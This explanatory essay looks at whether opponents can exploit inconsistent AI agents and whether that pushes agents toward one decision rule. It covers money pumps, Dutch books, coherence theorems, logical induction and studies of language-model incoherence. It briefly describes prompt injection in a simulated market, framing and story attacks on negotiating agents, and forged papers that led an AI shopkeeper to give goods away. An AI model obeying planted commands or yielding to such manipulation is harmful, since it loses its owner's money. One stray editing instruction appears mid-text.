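# Exploitation of inconsistent AI agents by other agents, and whether it pushes them toward one decision rule

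## What does it mean to exploit an inconsistent agent?

An AI agent is a program, now usually a language model with tools, that acts on someone's behalf, for example by searching, negotiating, buying or selling. Many such agents answer the same question differently when the wording, the order of the options or the earlier conversation changes. Decision theorists have long argued that an opponent who knows about such an inconsistency can make money from it. If so, competition might drive out inconsistent agents until those that remain all choose by one consistent rule. This argument depends on what counts as exploiting an inconsistency, which is narrower than getting the better of an agent in a deal.

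Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, charging $1 each time. The agent accepts every offer and ends up with A again and $3 less. The trader can then repeat the cycle. This is a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it with less than it started with. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives the example of a new professor who bribes a dean $20 for each swap among three job contracts, and ends up with the original contract and $60 less.

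Gustafsson grants that the simple pump can fail against an agent that foresees all three offers and reasons backwards. Such an agent would see that if it accepted B, it would then pay to swap B for A, leaving it with A and less money. It prefers C to that, so it would stop at C, having paid once for something it does prefer to A. Gustafsson builds other sequences that also exploit agents with foresight, and philosophers still dispute whether such arguments show that an unexploitable agent must follow one consistent rule. An agent that gets offers one message at a time from strangers doesn't know the future offers it would need to reason backwards.

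An agent with inconsistent probabilities can be exploited in the same way. Suppose it puts 51% on rain tomorrow and 51% on no rain, and treats those numbers as fair prices. It will pay 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and another 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. The pair costs $1.02 and pays exactly $1, so the agent loses two cents whatever the weather. (The numbers come from William Talbott's 2008 supplement in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*.) In general, if the agent prices an event at p and its opposite at q, it loses p + q − 1 on each pair of tickets. If p and q add to less than one, the opponent buys the tickets from the agent instead of selling them. A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, made at the agent's own stated probabilities, that loses the agent money in every outcome.

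A sure loss of this kind arises only if someone actually places the bets and settles them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's main entry on the subject explains at length. An agent with bad probabilities may never meet a bettor clever enough to use them, or it may refuse to bet. It could even meet someone who takes the wrong side of every bet and hands it a sure gain. Exploitability is therefore different from exploitation. Exploitability is the most that a stated class of opponents could take from an agent, whether or not anyone does. Exploitation occurs when an opponent gains at the agent's expense by choosing offers that make use of a weakness in how the agent decides. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures exploitability as the largest profit an arbitrageur (a trader who profits from inconsistent prices) could guarantee by betting against a model's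 forecasts. Nobody can trade on those forecasts, so the profit is hypothetical.

An agent can be inconsistent in two ways. It may give different choices, prices or probabilities for the same question, or it may give answers that cannot all fit together, like the two 51% forecasts. The first violates a principle that the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), call invariance: different descriptions of the same problem should lead to the same choice. People readily break this principle. When researchers described two lung cancer treatments by how many patients survive, 18% of respondents preferred radiation to surgery, compared with 44% when they described the same figures by how many patients die.

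In another of their examples, Tversky and Kahneman gave people two choices to make together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and the second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Of the respondents, 73% chose the sure gain and the risky loss. Together, those give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, which almost nobody chose, gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case. When people saw the sums already added, everyone chose the better pair. An opponent who could decide how to present the gambles could therefore gain up to $10 per person.

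Researchers now run tests of this kind on language models. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), for instance, checks whether a model assigns the same probability to an event when it is described differently, and separately whether the probabilities of an event and its complement add up to one.

### Four ways to lose to an opponent

People also use "exploit" more loosely. In Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, the researcher Jiaxin Pei says, "Stronger agents can exploit weaker ones to get a better deal." In this sense, a good negotiator can exploit a bad one even if both are consistent. An agent can also lose because it believes something false or obeys an instruction that its opponent has hidden in a message. Only losses from inconsistency give an agent's owner a reason to make its choices more consistent.

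Most losses can be classified by asking whether the agent would have refused the same offer in another wording, order or context. If so, the loss comes from inconsistency. "The same offer" means the same goods at the same price, with the same factual claims and no instructions attached. An agent that changes its answer because it has learned a new fact is doing nothing wrong.

*A Push Down the Mountain* (2026) comes close to testing this directly. A simulated counterparty, labelled UBS, asked a trading agent six times per episode to trade in a particular direction. The agent's trading instructions stayed the same and only the framing of the request varied, so the experiment isolates the agent's sensitivity to framing very well. The agent complied 5% of the time under neutral wording, 18% when the request appealed to credit, 25% when it appealed to loss and 33% when it appealed to blame. It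 would therefore have declined many of the trades it made under blame if the wording had been neutral. However, the harm fell on clients rather than on the agent's own account. Simulated losses to clients with stop-loss orders (standing orders to sell once a price falls far enough) rose from $0.76 million to $2.81 million over ten episodes.

The order in which offers arrive can change an agent's choice, just as their wording can. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market from Microsoft Research in which AI assistants buy from AI-run restaurants and contractors. The assistants took the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never took the third. An assistant that would accept a proposal if it arrived first but reject it if it arrived third is inconsistent, though arguably not erratic. This hurts the customer only when the first offer is worse than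 a later one.

The last sentence was in the first person and should be replaced with this one: "Such an assistant need not be erratic, since taking the first acceptable offer is also a rule, though a poor one wherever waiting does little harm."

Weak bargaining looks different from inconsistency. In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic had its Claude models trade employees' belongings in four parallel markets. The same broken folding bike, with the same buyer and seller, went for $65 when the larger model, Opus, sold it and $38 when the smaller one, Haiku, did. Anthropic did not test whether rewording the $38 offer would have changed Haiku's response, but the sale of a lab-grown ruby suggests how such price gaps arise. Haiku asked $40 and came down to $35, while Opus asked $60 and let rival bidders push the price to $65. Rewording the buyer's offer would not have raised Haiku's low opening price.

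Some bad deals take little effort from the opponent. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), a Claude Sonnet 5 buyer that knew a good was worth 41.4 to it accepted a price of 55 from a seller whose only tactic was to start at 70.

A perfectly consistent agent may also accept an offer backed by false statements. Some sellers in *Magentic Marketplace* advertised invented awards and certifications, and several models paid them more as a result. An agent may refuse the same offer without the claimed award, but it would then be responding to different information. In discussing money pumps, Gustafsson similarly points out that losing to someone who knows more than you need not be a sign of irrationality.

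An agent can also believe a lie without losing to the liar. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) scored bargaining agents for credulity, from 0 (very distrustful) to 4 (fully trusting). Agents that did not know their opponent's price limit averaged between 2.25 and 2.69 against opponents that knew both limits and routinely misled them. Yet the uninformed side got the better price, because it opened more aggressively and the informed side conceded more.

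Manipulating an agent with hidden instructions is different from exploiting its inconsistency. Sellers in *Magentic Marketplace* could plant text that posed as a command from the system's operator. Against GPT-4o and two small open models, this often redirected all payments to the cheating seller, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely reacted. MIT Sloan (2026) reports from a negotiation competition that such attacks can be highly effective between AI negotiators. A careless use of the test would count this as inconsistency, because the same meal at the same price might well have gone unsold without the planted command. But the command doesn't reword the offer. It makes the agent mistake whom it works for, which could happen even to an agent that ranks every meal on the menu flawlessly.

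Many cases are mixed. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues gave a seller agent ten coffee beans that it valued at $4 each, so any sale below $4 was a loss. When GPT-5 played both sides for 1,000 rounds with no special tactics, it never made a losing deal. When the researchers gave the buyer odd stories generated from Wikipedia articles to use, some sellers accepted prices below $4.

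- One story treats the beans as hostages and the cash as ransom. It asserts nothing about the world, so a seller that gives way has given way to wording.
- Another warns that a climate crisis will make the beans worthless. A seller that believed this would be right to take $2, and the fault lies in the belief.
- A third claims that the buyer's payment software cannot go above $2. Here the false belief is not enough to explain a sale, because a seller that swallows the whole story should still keep beans worth $4 to it.

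Huang and colleagues count losses by model and not by story, so how the losses divide between belief and wording is unknown.

A test by Wall Street Journal reporters, whose account To Vima republished, is even harder to classify. The reporters showed an AI shopkeeper forged company papers and board minutes, and it made everything free. The loss looks like the result of a false belief, but inconsistency may also have contributed. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs suggested that the agent may have broken down because its context window, the text a model can take into account at once, had filled up. If they are right, the same forgery might have failed when the window was less full.

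### What selection pressure needs

Tversky and Kahneman listed "competition favors rational individuals and organizations" among the standard defences of rational-choice theory, but did not think it rescued the theory as a description of people. For AI agents, the claim depends on selection pressure, in which people change, replace or stop using the agents that lose, so that later agents lose less in that way. This requires that agents differ in how exploitable they are, that losses occur, that someone notices the losses and traces them to their cause, and that the response changes later agents. Whether each condition holds is an empirical question, and there is no selection pressure if any of them fails.

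Agents do seem to differ. Andrews and Sarkar found a roughly hundredfold gap between the most and least coherent of fifteen models.

It is less clear whether such losses actually occur. Contributors to an old forum thread, *Real-world examples of money-pumping?*, struggled to find a single clear case among humans. Gamblers' losses, for example, may reflect a taste for excitement or false beliefs about the odds rather than inconsistent preferences. Several contributors suspected that each cycle earns too little to justify the effort of finding it, and that victims soon catch on or run out of money. The evidence on preference cycles in AI models is conflicting. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found that twelve models ranked investments almost perfectly transitively, which would leave few cycles to exploit. But *Multiple latent orderings better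 predict language model preferences* (2026) reports significant intransitivity, beyond what noise explains, in every combination of model and dataset tested. Buchanan and Foster's models did react to an option's position in the menu and to the addition of a plainly worse third option. An opponent today would probably gain more by exploiting those effects than by running a literal money pump.

Owners don't always notice when an agent does badly, and if they don't, they have no reason to replace it. In Project Deal, participants rated the fairness of Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06 on a seven-point scale. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku.

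The response may also be temporary. In 2025 Anthropic had Claude run a small office shop, where employees repeatedly talked it into giving discounts. One employee pointed out that an employee discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were employees. Claude agreed and announced that it would drop discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

In the second phase of *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic, among other changes, prompted the agent running the shop to check prices and delivery times before quoting them, and let it see what it had paid for its stock. These changes are patches, which are repairs aimed at one known failure. A patch can be made in the prompt, in the surrounding software, or by training on that failure. General training, by contrast, is meant to make an agent decide in the same way across cases, including cases it never trained on. *Understanding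 as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes a version of general training that includes Dutch books in the training objective.

The difference matters because the claim about competition concerns consolidation, the change from many local habits of choice to one decision rule that settles choices across many kinds of situation. A patch can stop a loss without consolidation. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned an open model so that its choices closely matched a preset attitude to risk. This replaced whatever the model did before with one rule, but only for choices between investments.

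## Does an agent that cannot be exploited have to follow one consistent rule?

The idea that competition pushes AI agents toward one decision rule draws on an older argument in decision theory. Writers on AI safety call it the coherence argument, and it has three steps.

1. If an agent does not maximise expected utility, some series of offers will lead it into a dominated choice. Such a choice leaves it worse off in some respect it cares about, and better off in none, than another choice it could have made.
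2. Sufficiently capable agents will not make dominated choices.
3. So sufficiently capable agents will maximise expected utility.

An agent maximises expected utility if it chooses as if it gave each possible outcome o a fixed number u(o), called the outcome's utility, and always picked the option with the highest expected utility. If an option leads to o₁ with probability p₁, to o₂ with probability p₂ and so on, its expected utility is p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + …. Maximising expected utility would be a very strong form of consolidation, because the same numbers would determine the agent's choices among flights, suppliers and insurance policies. The argument leaves open what the agent values and whether it should count only what its act causes or also what its act is evidence for.

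The best-known version is Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). In one of its examples, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she has lost 3 apples and gained nothing. She gave 4 apples for each orange she got, but accepted only 2 and 3 apples for the oranges she gave up, and no single exchange rate fits all three trades. Yudkowsky extends this reasoning to more kinds of goods and then to gambles. He grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but suggests that a machine far cleverer than people might still look coherent to them because they couldn't spot its mistakes.

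Yudkowsky presents the first step as the upshot of a large family of "coherence theorems". Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, an entry on the website for which he wrote the essay, is more tentative and suggests only that "we might be able to prove some kind of theorem" of this sort. The philosopher Elliott Thornley went through the theorems that people usually cite and objected that none of them has this conclusion. The most famous, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, shows that an agent's choices fit the expected-utility pattern exactly when its preferences meet four conditions:

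- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does when both come with the same chance of getting some third thing instead.
- Continuity: no outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.

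The theorem isn't about losses. Dutch book arguments are, but they constrain an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated choices but assumes completeness and transitivity. The first step of the coherence argument therefore needs money pumps, which work only under certain assumptions about how the agent chooses.

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson tries to construct a pump against agents that violate each condition. By his own account, he succeeds for the first three and comes close for continuity. His arguments for full transitivity, for the stronger form of independence and for continuity all assume completeness. He asks whether certain preferences are irrational, which only requires that a pump be possible, and he says explicitly that he does not assume such situations are likely to arise. Competition, however, creates selection pressure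 against those preferences only if agents actually lose something by having them.

### Ways out of a losing cycle

The agent described earlier prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A trader who charges $1 a swap can lead it from A to C, then to B, and back to A. But if the agent foresees all three offers, it stops at C.

Gustafsson's reply to foresight is a different series of offers, the Upfront Money Pump. The trader first asks for $1 to go away. If the agent refuses, he will offer B for A, and if it refuses that too, he will offer C for A. The agent reasons backwards:

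- At the last offer it would take C, which it prefers to A.
- So at the second offer the real choice is between B and C, and it would take B.
- So at the first offer the real choice is between B and keeping A with $1 less. It prefers A by more than a dollar, and it pays.

Because it looked ahead, the agent has now paid for something it could have kept for free. Gustafsson extends the series so that the agent pays over $1,000,000. The trap works only if the agent knows the whole plan and believes the trader will carry it out. An agent without this knowledge and belief is safe from the trap, but the simple three-swap pump still works on it.

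Resolve would stop the upfront pump. The agent decides at the outset to refuse the demand and both swaps, and keeps to this even at the last offer, when it would rather have C. Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of this idea and rejects them all. He calls it irrational for the agent to act against its own preference at the last offer. If the agent changes its preferences to fit the plan, then it needed different preferences to escape, and "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments". If it makes itself unable to accept, it has used an option that the original problem did not contain and that might have a downside. If it values sticking to the plan for its own sake, it is honouring a sunk cost.

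Even if these replies are right that the resolute agent is irrational, they don't show that it loses money. A developer can write a rule into the software around the model that blocks certain trades, whatever the model comes to prefer during the conversation. Gustafsson would say that this changes the decision problem, but that is what the developer wants. Selection pressure has the same effect on an agent whether it avoids a loss through good preferences or because the software blocked a payment.

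The agent could also stop trading once it has lost. *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (Levy, 2014) traces this suggestion to Frederic Schick, who pointed out that the victim may "get the drift". In the three-swap sequence, the agent would notice that it holds A again with $3 less, and refuse the fourth offer. This limits the loss to one cycle if the agent remembers the earlier trades. An assistant that keeps no memory between conversations could lose $3 in each one.

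Defenders of money pumps often answer that their argument does not depend on the lost money. Levy quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who said of Dutch books that "there aren't so many sneaky Dutchmen around". For Lewis, the problem is that the victim holds two contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction. Gustafsson once removed the trader and had the agent choose from A, B and C at once, so that whatever it picks, it prefers another option. Levy replies that preferences between pairs do not settle a choice among three, and that the agent could pick at random or by some other procedure. Since this dispute is not about losses, it has little bearing on what competition would do.

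### Options the agent does not rank

The most serious problem for the coherence argument is agents that leave some options unranked. For example, a purchasing agent might judge offers on price and delivery time, and prefer one offer to another only if it is at least as good on both and better on one. This agent has no preference between a cheap, slow delivery and an expensive, fast one. It isn't indifferent between them either, because an indifferent agent would prefer whichever offer became a dollar cheaper, and this agent would still have no preference. Its preferences are incomplete, and no assignment of utilities can represent them, because utilities would rank every pair of offers as better, worse or equal.

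Now suppose this agent does not rank three offers, A, B and C, against one another, even when a few dollars change hands. It may accept all three swaps, because none of them gives it something worse than what it has, and end up with A and $3 less. To prevent this, Thornley suggests a simple policy of never choosing anything worse than an option already turned down. The agent gave up A at the first swap, and A with $3 less is worse than A, so it refuses the third swap. It keeps B, having paid $2. This result is not dominated, because the agent does not rank B with $2 less below A.

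Thornley argues that this policy protects the agent from every money pump aimed at incomplete preferences and never makes it act against a preference. His proof assumes that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which trades are coming and can reason backwards. If he is right, an agent can be capable and unexploitable without maximising expected utility, and the first step of the coherence argument is false.

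Gustafsson gives a money pump for incomplete preferences. The agent starts with A, and a trader asks for $1 to go away. If the agent refuses, he asks for $2. If it refuses again, he offers B for A, and if it refuses that, he offers B for A plus $1. The agent might accept or refuse this last offer, since it does not rank A against B with $1 less. A cautious agent would therefore accept the earlier offer of B for A, to avoid ending up with B and a dollar less. It does not rank B against A with $2 less either, so when asked for $2 it might pay, or it might refuse and then take B. If it refuses the first demand, it therefore risks paying $2 and can expect nothing that it prefers to paying $1, so it pays the $1.

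An agent with Thornley's policy would not be exploited this way. If it has refused to pay $1, it won't pay $2, and if it has refused B, it won't take B with a dollar less. It can refuse every offer and keep A. Gustafsson considers a similar policy of following a plan unless you prefer not to. He grants that this policy would block his pump if rationality required it, but he doubts that rationality does. The earlier offers are gone by the time the last one is made, and he sees nothing irrational in then taking B with a dollar less. He may be right, but an agent can follow a policy that rationality permits without requiring, and this one saves it a dollar.

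It is less clear that developers will build agents like this. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that people who provide preference data for aligning AI systems generally have to choose between two alternatives and can't answer that the two can't be compared. A developer who wanted an agent to leave some options unranked would probably have to collect different data or add the policy separately.

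Thornley later softened his position. A commenter described an agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but does not rank A against C. Given a free choice between A and C, it might take C, then pay a penny to swap C for B and another to swap B for A. It ends up with A but is two pennies poorer. An agent that knew about the later offers would have chosen A at once. Thornley said he had become less convinced that advanced AI agents will know their trades in advance. Without that knowledge, he said, there may be reason to expect their preferences to be transitive, though he thought other considerations pointed the other way. He did not withdraw his claim about completeness. Surprise offers might therefore push agents to remove cycles from their preferences while leaving many pairs of options unranked, which falls well short of having a single utility function over all options.

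### Cycles that disappear, and cycles that are hard to find

Some agents only seem to have cyclic preferences. Levy recounts an example from the philosopher John Broome in which Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to visiting Rome. Maurice thinks staying at home looks cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, but not when it is Rome. If "home when I could have climbed" and "home when I could have gone to Rome" are different outcomes, he is ranking four outcomes rather than three, and his preferences contain no cycle.

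If this move were always available, no one could have cyclic preferences, and a ban on them would rule nothing out. Gustafsson limits it by treating two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them. Maurice can rationally care about cowardice, but not about the mere fact that another option was available. People will disagree about which differences it is rational to care about. For an AI agent acting on someone's behalf, the owner's view should decide. If an agent pays three fees and ends up with the hotel booking it started with, its owner has lost money, even if the agent treats the two bookings as different outcomes. An owner who cares how the agent treated the other hotels along the way might also consider the outcomes different.

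An exploiter may be unable to profit even from an agent whose preferences really do form a cycle. *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump*, a short online essay, describes a hypothetical agent whose cyclic preferences are so slight that it won't pay even the smallest possible price to act on them. The essay concedes that such an agent is almost indistinguishable from an indifferent one, so this exception matters little in practice.

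The effort of searching matters more. With ten goods, there are 45 pairs to ask about and 120 sets of three that could contain a cycle. The exploiter must also find out how much the agent will pay at each step, and finish before the agent or its owner becomes suspicious. But if thousands of people use the same model, an exploiter could search once in private and use the result on all of them. How consistent an agent must be to stay safe therefore depends on how much searching its opponents can do.

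### Exploiters with limited computing power

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) made this dependence precise for probabilities. It starts from the premise that the usual Dutch book standard is too demanding. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, the laws of probability require an agent to be as sure of that as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, because both are mathematical truths. A bettor who has computed the digit can exploit any agent that hasn't. To be completely safe, an agent would have to know every logical truth.

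They therefore limited the bettors' computing time. Each day, the agent posts a price between $0 and $1 for every statement in a formal language, and a share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true. A slow process proves theorems in the background. The bettors, called traders, buy and sell at the posted prices using strategies they must compute in polynomial time, so the time allowed on day n can grow no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader exploits the agent if, across all outcomes that the proofs so far have not ruled out, its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains have no limit.

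Suppose the agent always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 100, the trader has risked at most $50. From then on it makes 50 cents a day forever, so it exploits the agent. A logical inductor is an agent that no such trader can exploit. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a brief restatement of the theory, calls it a partial solution to the problem of reasoning without knowing every logical truth.

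Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet this standard. For any one trader, the program can find prices at which that trader would not want to buy or sell. It combines the traders into a single "supertrader", adding more each day, and finds such prices for the supertrader.

If no trader can exploit the prices, they must become consistent. If a price kept swinging from below 40 cents to above 60, a trader could make at least 20 cents each time by buying low and selling high, so every price must settle down. If a statement and its double negation, which make the same claim, kept different prices, a trader could buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one, so the two prices must converge. Similar trades force the prices of all related statements to obey the laws of probability exactly in the limit.

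A logical inductor's prices may be inconsistent on any particular day. It could post absurd prices for a million days and still meet the definition, because a trader would make only a finite profit from them. Garrabrant and colleagues show that it learns many patterns long before the proofs arrive, but their guarantees on how fast it becomes consistent are poor, and they call the algorithm impractical. It also sets only probabilities and does not choose between actions, so it does not support the coherence argument's claim about preferences.

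Even so, the theorem supports the view that correcting exploits can add up to general consistency. The program isn't given the laws of probability as a rule, but comes to obey them by denying profits to one trader after another. However, the program eventually takes account of every trader in the class, and the traders never stop. A real agent meets only the opponents who look for its weaknesses, and its developer will replace it after a limited time. The result also depends on how capable the traders are. Garrabrant and colleagues note that stricter limits on the traders would give "dumber" inductors, which run faster. An agent that has faced only weak exploiters may therefore be consistent only in the ways they can check.

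Another advantage of the program over a developer who fixes exploits one at a time is that each day it sets its prices against all the traders it has included so far. Suppose a trader finds that an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the developer tells the agent to refuse that series of swaps, the other 119 sets of three among ten goods remain unchanged. If the developer instead makes the agent prefer A to C, the repair may create a new cycle. For example, an agent that already preferred C to D and D to A would now prefer A to C, C to D, and D to A.

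## How much could an opponent take from the inconsistencies of current models?

Andrews and Sarkar calculated the most that a bettor could be sure of taking from fifteen language models. They showed each model the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and asked about the next day's return, which could fall into one of four ranges. The ranges combine into 14 events, such as "the lowest range" or "either of the middle two". They asked each question in a separate session, because different users of a deployed model don't share a conversation. The test covered 100 combinations of stock and date.

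They then treated each stated probability as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens, and calculated

max over b of min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), where Σᵢ|bᵢ| ≤ 1.

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for event i, and bᵢ is how much of a ticket on that event the bettor buys, or sells if bᵢ is negative. Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens when the return falls in range j, and 0 if it doesn't. The sum is the bettor's total profit if the return falls in range j. The "min" is the profit in the bettor's worst range for a given set of tickets, and the "max" is the highest such profit over all allowed sets. Without the cap on b, a bettor could multiply any sure profit indefinitely. Linear programming, a standard method for such problems, gives the exact answer, which is zero if the probabilities are consistent with one another.

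In one particularly incoherent set of answers, the model put the chance of a return between −1 and 0 at 0.4000, measuring returns in standard deviations of the stock's recent returns. It put the chance of a return between 0 and 1 at 0.3833, and the chance of one between −1 and 1 at 0.8167. The first two should add up to the third, but they come to 0.7833. So the bettor buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sells a third of a ticket on the wide one. If the return lands between −1 and 1, one of the bought tickets pays what the bettor owes on the sold one. Otherwise, no ticket pays. Either way, the bettor keeps the difference in price, (0.8167 − 0.7833)/3, or about 0.011, which is $11 on tickets with a total face value of $1,000.

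The same number measures how inconsistent the prices are. It is the smallest amount by which each price must be allowed to rise or fall to make them all consistent. In the example, raising the two narrow prices by 0.011 and lowering the wide one by 0.011 makes them consistent.

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from August 2025, was the most coherent of the fifteen. The sure profit against it averaged 0.002, or $2 on $1,000 of tickets, and reached 1% on only 6 of the 100 stock-days. The sure profit against Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent, averaged 0.199, or $199. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fell in between, so newer models are not always more coherent. Models with more coherent prices tended to forecast better, but the models differed far less in accuracy than in coherence.

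Andrews and Sarkar ran their further experiments on GPT-OSS-120B alone. Adding questions about two stocks at once raised the sure profit by 0.0024, which is more than the average profit in the simple test. Part of this increase comes from asking more questions, since extra tickets can only help the bettor. But when they kept the number of questions fixed and varied only how closely the answers were logically linked, the closely linked sets still gave more profit.

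### When the opponent chooses the words

Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect. Andrews and Sarkar tested short notes from the person asking, adding the same note to all 14 questions each time. Even "I had coffee this morning, by the way" made the forecasts significantly less coherent. An expression of optimism and the remark "my gut says the probability is around 70%" had the largest effect, raising the sure profit about tenfold. The gut feeling probably pulls the forecasts for an event and its opposite both towards 70%, when the two should add up to 100%.

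A real opponent would have more freedom, because he could attach a different note to each question. Every event would then have several prices, one for each wording, and he could buy at the lowest and sell at the highest. Andrews and Sarkar did not test this, but by their formula he could never do worse than if he used one note throughout.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* compared prices across question formats in small models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Prices were nearly coherent within one format, but bets across formats, or on a statement and its negation, gave sure profits of up to 0.15 per unit staked. The paper attributes this to how models learn. Suppose half the writers in the training text assert a claim and half deny it, and the two groups write in different styles. A model that predicts text perfectly will learn that style is a clue to whether the writer asserts the claim.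 It might then give the claim a 60% chance when the question comes in one style and 40% in the other, and a bettor who asks in both styles makes 20 cents on a pair of $1 tickets. Style is a real clue for predicting text, but when a customer or a rival writes to an agent, it is "the asker's free choice" and carries no information about the claim.

### Separate conversations and new evidence

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal asked three models about politics, business and war rather than stock returns. They built 30 scenarios from an existing set of forecasting questions: ten that reworded a question, ten that paired an event with its opposite, and ten that raised a threshold step by step. When they asked each question in a new conversation, almost every model failed more than half of the scenarios of each kind.

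Some of the gaps were wide. Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a low reasoning setting, gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by September 2026 and an 88% chance that it would not. A bettor who sold it a $1 ticket on each outcome at those prices would have made 23 cents for sure, or 0.115 per unit staked on Andrews and Sarkar's scale. The model also gave Russia a 60% chance of controlling at least 70% of the Donbas and an 80% chance of controlling at least 75%. A bettor could buy the first ticket from it for 60 cents and sell it the second for 80, keeping at least 20 cents because the first ticket pays whenever the second does.

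The failure rates are probably a little too high, because some of the paired questions are not exact opposites. In one pair, the first question is whether Elon Musk will "be removed" as chief executive of Tesla, and the second is whether he will still hold the job on a certain date. If he resigned, the answer to both would be no, so a model can reasonably give probabilities that add up to less than one. Any deviation from one, however small, also counted as a failure.

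When the three researchers put the same questions in a single conversation, failures fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Andrews and Sarkar also found that GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence almost disappeared when it got all 14 questions at once. These models can evidently apply the rules of probability when the answers are side by side. An opponent who wants to exploit them should therefore open a fresh conversation for every bet. To prevent this, an owner could give the agent a record of the prices it has already quoted.

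*From Prompts to Posteriors* also tested how models revise their probabilities when they receive evidence. The models had to identify invented proteins from measurements, and the prompt included all the statistics they needed to work out the correct probabilities. The correct probability for one protein was 97%. Gemma 4 31B gave 64% when it had to answer immediately, and exactly 97% when it could reason first. In a harder version that no formula solves, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 85% for a protein whose true probability was 26%, after describing the results of a simulation it had no way to run. It gave 27% when it had a tool for running code.

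The researchers did not bet against these revisions, but a bettor could. Suppose that before the measurement an agent will pay 97 cents for a $1 ticket on the protein, to be refunded unless the measurement gives a specified result. If it does give that result, the agent lowers its price to 64 cents. The bettor, who sold the ticket for 97 cents, buys it back for 64 and keeps 33 cents. Otherwise, the bettor refunds the 97 cents and loses nothing. This works only if the agent gets the earlier price right. An agent that makes the same mistake both times avoids the sure loss, but anyone who does the calculation can still make money from it on average.

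Incoherence hurts a forecaster's accuracy even when nobody bets. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' forecasts satisfied selected consistency rules. Andrews and Sarkar credit it with finding, as they did, that more coherent models are more accurate, and with showing that incoherent forecasts can be improved on average without knowing what will happen. The Taiwan forecasts show how this is possible. They add up to 123%, and subtracting 11.5 points from each gives 23.5% and 76.5%. Forecasts are often scored by adding up the squared errors, where lower is better. The correction lowers this total from 1.197 to 1.170 if there is a blockade, and from 0.137 to 0.110 if there isn't. A developer who only wants accurate forecasts therefore already has a reason to make them more coherent, so an improvement in coherence is not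 by itself evidence of exploitation.

### Cycles in what models prefer

The preference cycles needed for a classic money pump seem to be rarer in more capable models. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot, then checked random sets of three outcomes for cycles. The largest models of the time had cycles in fewer than 1% of the sets, compared with the 25% expected from choosing by coin flip. However, the researchers evened out any habit of favouring the first option by asking about each pair in both orders and combining the answers, which an opponent wouldn't do.

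*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) did not remove the effect of the order in which options appeared. Twenty models chose between two questions or two work tasks and then started on the one they had chosen. Cycles again became rarer as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.67 for questions. Without the models that leaned heavily towards one position, the correlation weakened slightly to −0.60 for questions and shrank to −0.25 for work tasks, a value that could easily be due to chance. Some of the apparent gain in consistency may therefore come from more capable models being less influenced by which option comes first.

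Llama 3.3 70B was 257 times as likely to choose the task listed first as the one listed second when it liked the two equally. A trader could money-pump an agent like that even if its preferences among the goods contained no cycle. The trader would offer B for A with B listed first, then offer A for B with A listed first, and charge a fee each time. Nobody has reported running this trade on Llama, which might behave differently with money at stake.

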